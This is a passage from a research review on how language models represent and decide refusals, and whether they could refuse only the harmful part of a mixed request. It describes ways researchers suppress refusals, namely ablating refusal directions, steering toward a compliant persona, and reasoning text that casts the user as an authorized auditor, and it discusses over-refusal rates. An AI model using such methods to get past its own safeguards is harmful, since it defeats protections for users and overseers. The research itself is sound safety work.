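Adapting the steering to the task brings in information about which prompts need correcting. That information alone could make an intervention more selective, even with a single refusal direction, so it may explain part of the improvement. The result comes from one model and five tasks, so it is some evidence for separate controls, but not yet strong evidence.

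### A refinement more than a refutation

Arditi and colleagues' experiments showed that one direction is enough to switch refusal on and off in the models they tested. The single-direction account is wrong if it makes the stronger claim that only one direction can control refusal, as the cones and the trained vectors that Cheng's team compared show. Most of the later findings fit the weaker claim well. In those findings, different triggers come before the shared component, different reasons come after it, and many directions can activate it.

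Premise 1 therefore still holds for most safety refusals if we read it as a claim about one control rather than one direction. It is doubtful for refusals in general, because some "I can't" refusals remained after researchers removed a safety direction, and over-refusals responded to steering differently from correct refusals.

Even two fully separate controls would not be enough for component-level refusal, because each could still make the model refuse the whole request. For the phishing message, a control would have to affect the email without affecting the handout, and none of these studies tested for that.

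To test whether a refusal direction can control only part of an answer, one could ask for two kinds of harmful content in one message, such as a phishing email and a neighbor's home address, and ablate a direction linked only to fraud. If the model then wrote the email but withheld the address, the direction would control one part of the answer. If it fulfilled both requests, that would point to a single control for the whole message.

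## What the refusal decision reads and when it becomes fixed

Premise 3 is that a model sets its refusal signal once, for the whole request. If that is true, the number of dimensions in the signal hardly matters. A model with 15 refusal dimensions that made only one decision about the whole phishing message would refuse the handout along with the email.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, the study that repeated the reply-inversion test with mixed results. It covers four open models: OLMo 3 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B. Only GPT-OSS writes out its reasoning before it answers.

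### The signal at the end of the prompt

When a model answers immediately, whatever determines its first word must be in place by the end of the prompt. Several studies find that the refusal signal is strongest there. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether four reasoning models would eventually refuse, using each model's activations at 20 evenly spaced positions in the input. The predictions were weak over most of the request and improved sharply near the end. Activations partway through a request can't reflect the text that follows, but that alone would make the predictions improve steadily rather than suddenly.

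*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the safety signal is clearest in the assistant header, the template tokens that mark the start of the model's turn. When the researchers inserted header tokens partway through answers, the signal was strong at those tokens and much weaker in the words the model had generated. In chat models that answer immediately, the header normally appears once per reply, so there may be only one clear signal, and it covers everything the user asked. However, classifiers show where researchers can detect a signal, and the model may also use it elsewhere.

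In OLMo, many components contribute to the refusal signal at this position. The most influential attention head supplies 12% of the heads' refusal-specific contribution, and it takes 67 heads to reach 80%. A single direction can therefore combine contributions from dozens of components.

### A narrow channel with more than one dimension

The decision position has less room for information than the positions that hold the request. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, a methods note that accompanies the four-model study, measures this with the participation ratio. It estimates the effective dimension of a set of activations, or roughly how many directions they vary in:

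PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance of the activations along one of their main axes. If the activations vary equally along ten axes and not at all along the others, the ratio is 10. If they vary along only two axes, with variances of 9 and 1, the ratio is 10²/(81 + 1) ≈ 1.2, because 90% of the variance is along one axis.

| Model | Decision position | Last content token | Average over content tokens |
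|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 14.7 | 62.8 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.6 | 42.4 | 32.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.2 | 97.3 | 26.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 12.8 | not measured | not measured |

These figures come from about 240 texts per model, or 128 for GPT-OSS. The GPT-OSS figure is 9.4 without a rescaling step, which the other figures in the table also omit. The study's main text reports an effective dimension above 33 at content positions in the three models where the author measured it. The table's averages for Llama and Qwen are slightly lower than that, but in every comparison the effective dimension is clearly lower at the decision position than at content positions.

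So the channel has about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, which is few for an activation with thousands of entries but well above one. These numbers don't measure how many dimensions refusal has, because the ratio mostly reflects the axes with the most variance, and OLMo's refusal direction has unusually little variance. The decision position also holds the same template token in every prompt, while content positions hold different words, so activations at content positions would vary more regardless of how the model processes them.

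This channel seems able to carry at least two verdicts. Reblitz-Richardson also computed a moral-judgment direction at the decision position, from cases where the model was about to approve or disapprove of something. Its cosine with the refusal direction was 0.10 in OLMo and 0.08 in Llama. These low values are informative because random directions overlap much more in such a narrow channel than in the full activation space, with cosines of up to about 0.41 in OLMo and 0.51 in Llama. The separation was less clear in Qwen, where the cosine was 0.32, compared with 0.42 for random directions.

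If a model can represent both a moral judgment and a refusal decision at one token, it might also be able to encode there which part of the phishing message is harmful. The bottleneck doesn't rule this out, but the study did not test for it.

### Swapping part of one request into another

To find out what the refusal signal depends on, Reblitz-Richardson used interchange patching on matched pairs of requests. In one illustrative pair, a user asks for help embezzling money from an employer without getting caught, and another asks for help managing the employer's money honestly. The method has three steps:

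1. Run the model on both requests and save the activations.
2. Run it on one request again, but replace all or part of an activation with the corresponding part from the other request.
3. Measure how far this moves the refusal projection and the moral-judgment projection.

The toy activations from section 1 illustrate partial replacement. The harmful request (5, 5) has a refusal projection of 7.0 and the harmless request (2, 1) has one of 2.0, so replacing the whole harmful activation with the harmless one lowers the projection by 5.0. Replacing only the first number gives (2, 5), which has a projection of 5.2, a drop of 1.8. The partial replacement therefore produces 1.8/5.0 = 0.36 of the full effect.

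In the experiment, the part was a slice of the moral subspace, a set of directions along which morally loaded text differs from neutral text. The author widened the slice from one direction to 16 and recorded how much of the full effect transferred at each width. The table gives the results for OLMo.

| Directions swapped | Transfer to moral judgment | Transfer to refusal | 95% interval for refusal |
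|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.14 to 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.13 to 0.41 |

As the slice widens to include more directions, moral judgment responds to more of it, while the effect on refusal levels off near 0.24. Swapping random directions had almost no effect, but swapping a single harm direction transferred 0.33 of the refusal effect, about as much as swapping the whole 16-direction slice. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo's refusal signal depends on a harm cue and not on most of the moral information that the model's judgments use.

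That seems a fair account of what refusal takes from the moral subspace, but about three quarters of the refusal effect lies outside the 16-direction slice, and the harm direction alone misses about two thirds of it. Some of the rest may be harm-related information that a single direction doesn't capture, or it may be something else.

The refusal figures also rest on only 42 pairs, 23 from an original run and 19 from a replication. The new pairs on their own gave a similar curve, ending at 0.20, but were too few to settle the question. The judgment figures come from pairs that both runs shared, so they were not independently replicated. A direct test estimated the gap between judgment and refusal at 0.21, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. The author estimates that resolving the gap would take about 140 pairs. The leveling-off is therefore better supported than the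 size of the gap.

Patching also measured a projection, not whether OLMo refused, and a change in the projection at one layer does not reliably predict refusal. In a separate test, the author removed the refusal direction only at layer 16 while OLMo responded to 100 harmful requests. Refusals rose from 62 to 78 rather than falling. OLMo refused 33 requests it had previously answered and answered 17 it had previously refused. By contrast, removing a refusal direction from the model's weights, as Arditi and colleagues did, eliminated its refusals of requests from the same set.

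### Llama as the exception

Llama's refusal signal draws on much more of the moral subspace than OLMo's does. At layer 12, swapping the subspace in Llama transferred 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgment, while swapping the harm direction alone transferred 0.59. OLMo's figures at the same layer were 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgment, so the models do differ, but by less than comparing 0.85 with 0.24 would suggest. The author chose layer 12 from several plausible layers, and the published comparison gives no intervals for these figures.

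An ablation experiment also supports the difference. Removing Llama's refusal direction lowered its accuracy on 48 moral-judgment questions from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions left it at about 75%. The same kind of ablation did not reduce OLMo's accuracy. If Llama's refusals depend on broad moral information, removing its refusal direction should impair its moral judgment somewhat.

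The evidence for the other two models is weaker. In Qwen, refusal transfer reached 0.54, above the 0.38 for harm alone, but 19 pairs were too few to tell whether it was lower than judgment transfer. GPT-OSS had no patching test. Its refusal direction resembles its harm direction, which is only correlational evidence that refusal depends on harm.

This difference could affect how models respond to a mixed request. A verdict that depends mainly on a harm cue might be triggered by the fraudulent email however innocent the rest of the message is, while one that depends on more than that cue might also reflect the staff training. This is speculation, because each request in these pairs was either harmful or harmless as a whole. Even a verdict that depends on more than the harm cue could still apply to the whole message.

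### Requests of steadily worse intent

The five-level ladder in section 1, which runs from budgeting a paycheck to laundering money, tests whether refusals become more common as intent worsens. OLMo's refusal rate barely rose, going from 0% at the first level to 17%, 0%, 17% and 17% at the next four. OLMo refused none of the benign comparison requests.

OLMo is not generally reluctant to refuse, since it refused 57.5% of a separate set of harmful requests in one test setup and 62% in another. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that its refusals depend more on harmful wording than on harmful intent. This is plausible because the ladder keeps the wording as similar as possible across levels, which removes many of the cues such a model would use.

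The ladder therefore provides no good evidence of a graded refusal probability in OLMo. It isn't evidence of a sharp switch either, because it shows no level at which refusal turns on. A rate of 17% could also be one refusal in six requests. If the groups were that small, a single request could account for each change between levels.

Other models behave differently on requests of this kind. Llama refused nine of ten at baseline, and the author was able to write 36 pairs at three severity levels where its refusal rate was between 40% and 70%. Middle rates are thus common in Llama, at least near the boundary, but only 5.6% of the harmful items fell in a middle band for GPT-OSS, so its refusals look much more like a step. As with the steering curves in section 3, a middle rate across many requests doesn't show that any single request has an intermediate chance of refusal.

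### Early and late verdicts

Patching can also show when the refusal decision becomes fixed. If replacing the harmful content in an activation at some layer lowers the refusal signal, the signal could still change at that layer. If the replacement has no effect, the model may already have used the information. "Early" and "late" here refer to layers, all of which run before the model produces the first word of its answer.

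In Llama, swapping out harmful content lowered the refusal signal at layers 8, 12 and 14. At layer 16, halfway through the network, the change was only −0.014, with an interval from −0.084 to 0.052. In OLMo, the same swap clearly lowered the signal at layer 16, by 0.62. The author calls layer 16 the read layer because the study measures the refusal signal there in both models. Llama's refusal decision therefore seems to become fixed before the read layer, and OLMo's at that layer or later.

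Even in Llama, the refusal decision was fixed in only one direction at layer 16, since adding harmful content there still raised the refusal signal by 0.142 (interval 0.086 to 0.212). Both results at this layer come from the 36 pairs near Llama's refusal boundary, so the signal had room to move either way. The direction of the effects is more reliable than their size, as two runs of the removal test at Llama's layer 12 gave −0.11 and −0.57.

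A settled refusal signal doesn't guarantee a refusal. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) found that in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, later layers still affect whether the model expresses a refusal it has already computed. Steering those layers toward a compliant persona suppressed many refusals but also made many answers incoherent.

For a mixed request, the difference between Llama and OLMo may not matter much, since both models' verdicts could be fixed before they write anything. GPT-OSS differs in a more important way, because changing its written reasoning could turn some refusals into answers and some answers into refusals. The test covered no more than ten requests in each direction, so it shows that GPT-OSS's verdict can change after it reads the prompt but doesn't establish how often this happens.

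In OLMo and GPT-OSS, refusal seems to depend on a narrow harm cue, and the verdict settles late or stays open to reasoning. In Llama, refusal seems to depend on broad moral information, and the verdict settles early. Reblitz-Richardson presents this pattern as a hypothesis to test. It rests on three models that differ in family, size, tokenizer and training, and any of those differences could explain it. Qwen's result was too unclear to support or contradict the pattern.

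### How much reasoning can change the outcome

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before the answer, so they have more opportunities to settle on a refusal or revise it. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) measured how much the chain of thought affects refusal in four such models, using 2,446 harmful and borderline prompts. Each model wrote five chains of thought per prompt, and the researchers sampled five answers from each chain. A judge model scored every answer from 0 (flat refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

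If the prompt alone determined the outcome, answers that share a chain of thought should vary about as much as answers with different chains of thought. The table gives the average standard deviation of the scores.

| Model | All answers to a prompt | Answers sharing a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
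| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the reasoning made the answers more consistent in every model, but the averages exaggerate this effect because small groups tend to vary less. Suppose 24 of a prompt's 25 answers score 0 and one scores 1 by chance, regardless of the reasoning. The standard deviation is 0.20 across all 25 answers but averages only 0.08 within the five groups. This could account for much of the decrease in the first three rows, but not for the 93% decrease in GPT-OSS.

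Individual prompts provide clearer evidence. For one request about identity theft, the distilled Llama model always complied after two of its five chains of thought and always refused after the other three. The prompt was the same, so the difference must have come from the reasoning.

Such prompts seem to be a minority, especially for GPT-OSS. If a model's answers to a prompt were evenly split between 0 and 1, their standard deviation would be 0.5. GPT-OSS's average standard deviation was 0.045, so it gave much the same kind of answer to most prompts, whichever chain of thought it wrote. The prompt alone may not have determined those answers, because a model could also reason its way to the same outcome every time.

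Yamaguchi and colleagues then examined 32 prompts per model for which the reasoning clearly affected whether the model refused. In the distilled Llama model, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined the outcome. One opening could lead to refusal in all 15 runs, while another with nearly the same meaning led to compliance in almost all 15. In GPT-OSS, the outcome became fixed more gradually. The reason for this difference is unclear because the models differ in both size and training.

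Ri and colleagues emphasize how little reasoning changes the outcome. A classifier that used the activation at the first reasoning token, before any visible reasoning, ranked an eventual refusal above an eventual answer 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. The token itself was little help in predicting the outcome. After the first fifth of the reasoning, continuations from the same point rarely led to different outcomes. For each model, 70% to 97% of prompts had the same majority outcome with and without reasoning.

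These findings are compatible with those of Yamaguchi's group. A prediction that is right most of the time still allows the reasoning to decide some cases, and the first fifth of the reasoning includes the opening sentences that mattered so much in the distilled Llama model. Together, the two studies suggest that the end of the prompt strongly favors one outcome for most requests, and that early reasoning can decide the rest. Both studies include GPT-OSS, so its ability to change course in small tests shouldn't be mistaken for its usual behavior.

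Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, found that activations and written reasoning jointly support refusal in one distilled Llama model, so changing only one of them was less effective than changing both. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes other reasoning models, poorly aligned ones, whose refusal signal stays high throughout the reasoning and then drops at the template tokens just before the answer. Measuring the signal only at the end of the user's prompt would miss that drop.

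### A verdict on the whole request

If a model makes a single refusal decision for the whole message before writing the first word of its response, that would explain blanket refusal better than the dimension of the refusal representation does. The model would refuse the handout because the email is in the same message, however many directions the refusal signal uses. The evidence for this explanation is moderate, and it is stronger for some parts than for others.

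The best-supported claim is that a strong refusal signal is present by the end of the prompt, which both classifiers and patching indicate in models from several families. The evidence that this signal covers the request as a whole is less direct. Each request in the patching pairs had only one part, so patching could not distinguish a verdict on the whole request from a verdict on its harmful part. The signal probably does reflect the whole request, since it comes after the entire message and seems to gather information from across it, but this evidence isn't proof.

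The weakest part of premise 3 is the claim that the model sets the signal only once. Reasoning models sometimes set it more than once, and the patching results for the other models concern the layers before an answer begins, not the sentences that follow. The first words of an answer can also commit the model to a refusal, because the model continues from whatever it has written and, as Howard and colleagues note, safety training mainly shapes those first words. None of these studies tracked the refusal signal as a model moved from an acceptable part of its answer to an unacceptable one, so they can't show whether the signal would have changed between the handout and the email.

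## What refusing only the harmful part would require inside the model

To explain phishing and write the staff handout but decline to write the fraudulent email, a model needs to represent which part of the request is harmful, and that information has to affect the corresponding part of the answer. Researchers have found pieces of such a mechanism, but almost always while models handled requests that were entirely harmful or entirely harmless. No published study appears to track a model's activations while it answers a mixed request, so the requirements below come from reasoning about the task, and the evidence for each is indirect.

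### What one score for the whole message leaves out

Suppose the model, assessing each part separately, would score the explanation 1, the handout 1 and the email 7 on a harm scale. A single score for the whole message might be the highest of these or their average. The table compares the phishing message with three others.

| Readings for the three parts | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7 (the phishing message) | 7 | 3 |
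| 7, 1, 1 (harmful part first) | 7 | 3 |
| 7, 7, 7 (all harmful) | 7 | 7 |
| 3, 3, 3 (all slightly questionable) | 3 | 3 |

The phishing message has the same maximum score as one that is harmful throughout, and the same mean score as one with three slightly questionable parts. Neither score shows where the harmful part is. With the steep gate from section 3 (k = 3) and a threshold of 4, a model that used the maximum would refuse the whole phishing message more than 99.9% of the time. One that used the mean would refuse it 5% of the time and otherwise write everything, including the email.

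The model can fulfill or decline each of the three parts, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns. Specifying one takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, one per part. A single number could encode all three bits if the patterns were numbered from 0 to 7, but that number wouldn't measure harm. Patterns with adjacent numbers, such as 3 and 4, wouldn't necessarily be similar, and a gate that refuses everything above a threshold couldn't recover the three decisions from the number.

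It seems more natural for a model to keep the readings separate. It could hold them in three dimensions of one activation, as (1, 1, 7), or at three token positions, one at the end of each part of the request. It could also use one number that changes as the model writes, staying at 1 during the explanation and the handout and rising to 7 at the email. With the same gate, the chance of refusal would be about 0.01% for each of the first two parts and 99.99% for the third.

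That last arrangement, like the on/off switch in section 1, needs only one dimension. A one-dimensional refusal signal is therefore compatible with component-level refusal, provided the signal can change during the answer.

Extra numbers don't help if they all describe the whole request. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) classifies prompts by projecting the last token's activation onto a harm direction at every layer. The projection rises steadily through the layers for harmful prompts and stays flat or fluctuates for benign ones. This gives one number per layer, but a mixed request would still get a single curve, which wouldn't identify the email.

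For the one-dimensional arrangement to work, a model would have to meet three conditions:

- (a) It has harm information tied to the part of the request that the information concerns.
- (b) It has a refusal signal that can rise and fall during the answer.
- (c) That signal affects what the model writes next.

### Harm readings for parts of a text

Zhao and colleagues measured harmfulness once, at the end of the instruction. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) measured it at each word in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a linear classifier for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams and data theft, using ten prompts of that kind and ten harmless ones. They then wrote one prompt that combined five kinds of harm and scored each word. Phrases like "confidential company databases" and "collect sensitive information" scored high on the employment-scam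 classifier, so harm readings can vary a good deal within one prompt.

This result is promising for condition (a), but the prompt had no legitimate part for the classifier to ignore. The researchers also rescaled the scores within each prompt so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1, so even a harmless prompt would contain a word with the maximum score.

The classifiers were not very specific, either. When Shah and colleagues ran them on other text, the word "the" scored 0.94 for weapons. Nine of the ten highest-scoring words for weapons were also in the top ten for data theft, including "spokesman" and "Halifax". They acknowledge that many high-scoring words were harmless. They also found that the 55 directions lay almost entirely along one axis, so the employment scam classifier, for example, may mostly detect harm in general.

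Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, provide a clearer example. Their harm classifier, SIREN, reads activations from every layer of a model and averages them over all the tokens in a text. They trained it on whole prompts and responses, then applied it without retraining to longer and longer stretches of a text. In one case, a user asks a reasoning model to say something harmful. The score stays low while the reasoning covers what the user might want, then jumps when an insult appears.

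But averaging over all the text so far blurs the boundaries between parts. If the three parts of the phishing message were equally long, the running average would be 1, 1, 3 with the email last, but 7, 4, 3 with the email first, so the harmless part right after the email would score 4 instead of 1. Jiao's group avoided this by scoring tokens one at a time, but they illustrate the result only with word clouds of the safest and most harmful tokens. Their main test on partial texts measured whether SIREN detected harmful reasoning by the end of the unsafe passage, not whether its score fell again afterwards.

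Single words may be the wrong unit for the phishing message, because "phishing", "bank" and "password" could appear in both the staff handout and the fraudulent email. A better test would compare the activations at "phishing email" in "write a phishing email" and in "explain how a phishing email works". If the harm reading were high only in the first, it would reflect what the user wants done and not just the vocabulary.

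SIREN is also an extra network, trained on more than 200,000 labeled examples. Its success shows that the activations contain localized harm information, but the model itself may not use that information. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that it does. The paper replaced activations with harmless ones, one group of tokens at a time, and found that replacing the final group affected the output most. Harm information in the middle of a prompt may therefore matter mainly through its effect on the last tokens' activations, which would fit the narrow decision position in section 6. However, the earlier tokens' activations remain available while the model writes its answer, so it could still use them when it reaches the email.

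### Refusal signals during the answer

Most of the measurements in earlier sections stop before the answer begins. *HARC* extends them into the answer. The researchers collected three kinds of answers: helpful answers to harmless prompts, refusals of harmful prompts, and harmful answers to harmful prompts, which they obtained by ablating the refusal direction. They averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of each answer. If B, R and H are the averages for the benign, refusing and harmful answers, then

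harmfulness direction = H − B, refusal direction = R − H

with each direction scaled to length one. The table gives the cosine between the two at an early and a late layer.

| Model | Layer 12 | Layer 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.42 | 0.69 |

At layer 27, the directions are 74 degrees apart in Llama but only 46 degrees in Qwen. The researchers conclude that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately while writing, though they describe Qwen as closer to a single axis. They report the same separation in three more model families, but there they chose each model's layer using a score that increases with separation, so the pattern probably looks clearer than it would at a typical layer.

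Because the cosines are positive, going from a harmful answer to a refusal moves the activation further along the harmfulness direction, so the refusals scored higher on "harmfulness" than the harmful answers did, on average. A high reading partway through an answer therefore doesn't show that the model is writing something harmful, since it could also be refusing.

The experiment also can't show whether either signal moves, because it averages over 32 tokens, or about two dozen words. In a component-level answer to the phishing message, those words would cover the start of the explanation, and the email wouldn't come up until hundreds of words later.

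*HARC* reports that in Qwen, the refusal direction taken from the answer and the one taken from the end of the prompt had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 at layer 12 and 0.30 at layer 27. A researcher who used the usual prompt-side direction to track refusal through a mixed answer might therefore miss much of the signal.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* gives better evidence that a refusal signal can rise and fall within one stretch of generated text, because it measures a refusal score at every token of the prompt and the reasoning. The score comes from a classifier trained on 256 examples to predict refusal from the last token's activation. In poorly aligned models, the score climbs gradually before the late drop described in section 6. In better-aligned models, it stays high and in some cases rises further at the end.

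Refusing only the harmful part requires a signal that is low for the handout, high for the email and low again if another harmless item follows. The movements in this study all concerned one harmful request. Readings from the middle of the reasoning are also less certain than those from the end, where the researchers trained the classifier. They left out ambiguous answers because they believe a good model should "either provide a clear refusal or a helpful answer". That standard is reasonable for a request with one part, but it rules out the best answer to the phishing message, which is to help with the handout and refuse the email.

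Researchers can also track refusal through the words a model is about to write. *First Token Matters* (2026) translates each layer's activations in reasoning models into words. At the start of the reasoning, the last layers favored words like "Okay" and suppressed typical refusal words, even in runs that ended in a refusal. So a model can show almost no sign of refusal in its next-word probabilities at first and still refuse later. This is weak evidence about the internal signal, though, because these models tend to start reasoning with "Okay" anyway.

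*Beyond Token Positions* (2026) examines diffusion language models, which fill in the positions of an answer over many steps instead of writing from left to right. Refusal words often became leading candidates near the start of the answer, even in runs that ended with an unsafe answer. In those runs the refusal signal was weaker than in runs that ended safely, and other continuations then replaced the refusal words.

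Refusal can also begin partway through ordinary left-to-right generation. In a case study from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a model started to comply, detected the problem only after writing part of the answer, and finished its sentence before refusing.

Condition (b) looks plausible because refusal signals change during generation in several kinds of model. But none of these studies shows a signal changing because the model has moved from a legitimate item to a harmful one.

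### From the signal to the next words

Even a signal that rises at the email would achieve nothing if the model kept writing. *Any-Depth Alignment* tests whether models stop partway through a harmful answer by giving them the beginning of one as if they had written it themselves, then letting them continue. Without intervention, Gemma 2 9B refused within 50 tokens of a 500-token harmful opening in at most 1.3% of cases, depending on the dataset.

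The researchers then inserted the assistant header described in section 6 and let each model write up to 20 more tokens. Most of the well-aligned models now refused more than 95% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 had refused less than 25% of the time after 100 harmful tokens, but with the inserted header it refused more than 95% of the time even after 500.

This is good causal evidence that a refusal can start in the middle of an answer. It is weaker evidence on whether the refusal can cover only one item, because the method stops the whole answer as soon as the model refuses. If the phishing email came last, the user would already have the explanation and the handout, so the outcome would look like component-level refusal, but if the email came second, the user would never get the handout.

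The low refusal rates without the header suggest that the link in condition (c) is weak during ordinary writing. The test may understate the link for mixed requests, because its models were already well into harmful text, while a model that has just finished a handout has not yet written anything harmful. But that model has also been complying for several paragraphs, which might make it more likely to keep complying. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

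How long the signal lasts may also matter. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. When they added a harm direction at layer 10 in a single pass, refusal words became more likely at that layer, but the increase had disappeared by the output. When they added the direction at every generated token, the model refused 65% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered, compared with only about 13% for a random direction of the same size. The repeated steering also made the model refuse 4% of harmless prompts.

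Kompella and Mahajan infer that the refusal develops over the course of generation. Their two tests aren't quite comparable, since the first measured immediate word probabilities and the second measured finished answers, and a reasoning model's next word is rarely a refusal whatever the eventual outcome. Still, if they are right, a brief spike at the word "email" might not be enough, and the signal would have to stay high for a while. The repeated steering covered the whole generation and the researchers counted only whole refusals, so they don't know what steering only part of the answer would do.

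*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* traces the late drop in the refusal score to a small set of attention heads. Weakening those heads raised the score and, in poorly aligned models, cut the share of harmful answers to less than 10%. Components that act on the refusal signal near the end of the reasoning can therefore change the answer, although here too the whole answer changed.

Developers can try to strengthen the link through training. *HARC* fine-tunes a model so that the harmfulness and refusal directions become active together on harmful requests, both at the end of the prompt and in the first 32 tokens of the answer. Refusals of safe *XSTest* prompts fell from 10.9% to 3.5% in Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% in Qwen, so a tighter link need not make a model refuse more harmless requests. But the training data pairs every harmful prompt with an outright refusal. If it labeled mixed requests as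 harmful, the model would learn to refuse the handout too.

One could test conditions (b) and (c) directly by asking a model for three harmless items and adding the harm direction only while it writes the second. If the model declined the second item but completed the third, the temporary signal would have produced a refusal limited to that item. If it declined the third item as well, then removing the signal doesn't end the refusal it started, and a different mechanism would have to bring the model back to helping.

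### Planning a partial answer in advance

The three conditions assume that the refusal signal changes during the answer. One might object that a model could decide, before it writes the first word, to include the explanation and handout and leave out the email. It would then not need a refusal signal that rises and falls.

There is some evidence that models represent later parts of an answer before they start writing it. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on prompt activations to predict the length of the answer, the number of steps in a math solution, which animal would appear in a story, and which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning. The predictions were well above chance and usually carried over to a second dataset for the same task.

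It is less clear whether this amounts to planning. Hard questions tend to get long answers, so a classifier could predict length from a question's difficulty even if the model hadn't planned one. Dong's group didn't change the activations to see whether the answers changed too, and they didn't test refusals or partial answers. Their predictions of the story's animal and of whether an answer would be correct got worse in the middle of the answer and improved again toward the end. A plan that fades in the middle could cause trouble for a message with several parts. But they trained the classifiers on the prompt, so the information may have changed form rather than faded.

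Suppose a model does plan. The plan must still identify which parts to decline, so it needs the same three bits. The decision position probably has room for them, since section 6 put its effective dimension at about 8 to 15. The harder problem is applying the plan at the right time. Write the plan as (0, 0, 1), where 1 means "decline", and the model's place in the answer as (1, 0, 0) during the explanation, (0, 1, 0) during the handout and (0, 0, 1) at the email. Multiplying the matching entries and adding gives

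- explanation: 0 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 0 = 0
- handout: 0 × 0 + 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0
- email: 0 × 0 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1

The result is again a single number that changes as the model writes. With planning, the model would not have to judge harm a second time, but it would still need a signal that it has reached the email. Attention could provide that signal, because it lets the current token draw on whichever earlier token matches it. No study cited here shows attention doing this for refusals.

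Reasoning models can do this more simply by writing the plan down, for example by noting that they will provide the training material but not the email, and then following their own text. Their written reasoning can affect whether they refuse, as the distilled Llama model's opening sentences did in section 6. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the same openings had broadly similar effects in a second model distilled from the same teacher. One of the passages written for *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* to overturn GPT-OSS's refusals describes the user as an authorized safety auditor. Both experiments concern refusing or answering a whole request, but Yamaguchi and colleagues' method would suit mixed requests well. One could restart the model after each sentence of its reasoning and record which of the three parts each finished answer contains.

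A plan could also leave out the email without involving refusal. The model would write the explanation and the handout, add a line saying that it hasn't included the email, and stop. The computation might be much like that for following a two-item outline. The refusal direction might never become active, and a study that tracked only that direction would not detect the omission, even though the user had received the right answer.

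## Evidence that models can combine refusal with help

Models often refuse and help in the same answer, which is hard to reconcile with premise 4, that only the refusal signal affects which parts of a request the answer fulfills. Researchers have made such answers more common by steering models and by training them differently. But in most of these studies, the model picked a substitute for what the user requested, such as advice on spotting fraud instead of a fraudulent email. There is much less evidence that models can refuse part of a request and still provide the help the user asked for, such as the staff handout.

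### Scales from refusal to compliance

Zheng and colleagues, who studied how users react to refusals, sorted answers into five strategies. The table applies them to the three-part phishing message.

| Strategy | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | "I can't help with that" |
| Refusal with an explanation | "I can't help with that, because phishing is fraud" |
| Redirection | Declines, then points to general resources on email security |
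| Partial compliance | A few vague remarks on deceptive emails, with no explicit refusal |
| Full compliance | Explanation, handout and fraudulent email |

An answer that gives the full explanation and handout but directly refuses the email doesn't fit any of these, because the scale gives each answer a single position. A single position works well for the short, single-purpose questions in the study.

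A labeling guide from Howard and colleagues comes closer. It has four labels for how much of a request an answer provides:

- none: nothing the user asked for
- alternative: a substitute that the model chose, such as a safer version or general information
- partial: some of the requested content, with another part withheld
- full: essentially everything the user asked for

A response that gave the explanation and handout without the email would count as partial. If someone asked only for the email and got tips on reporting phishing instead, the response would count as an alternative.

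A single score for the amount of help would not distinguish a response that provides two of the three parts in full from one that provides two thirds of every part, including the fraudulent email. Both average 0.67. The single harm score in section 7 had a similar problem.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses two scores, one for legitimization (roughly, whether the answer treats the harmful aim as acceptable) and one for enablement (whether it provides material help toward that aim). An answer that warns against fraud but gives usable instructions for committing it can therefore still score high on enablement. But both scores concern the harmful aim, so neither would show whether the user got the handout.

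### How often partial answers occur

Howard and colleagues collected the four labels but didn't use them in their analysis, so they report no frequency for partial answers. They did find that in 31 of 8,512 refusals from seven models, the model started by complying and then explicitly declined. In 29 of those, it declined before providing any of the requested content, typically right after offering to help. The other two answers provided part of the content first.

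The study was poorly suited to detecting component-level refusal, which may be less rare than those numbers suggest. It cut answers off after 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words, so a reply to the phishing message would end before the handout was finished. Each test prompt also had only one expected response, either a refusal or an answer. A reply that first declined to write the email and then wrote the handout would not count, because it opens with a refusal.

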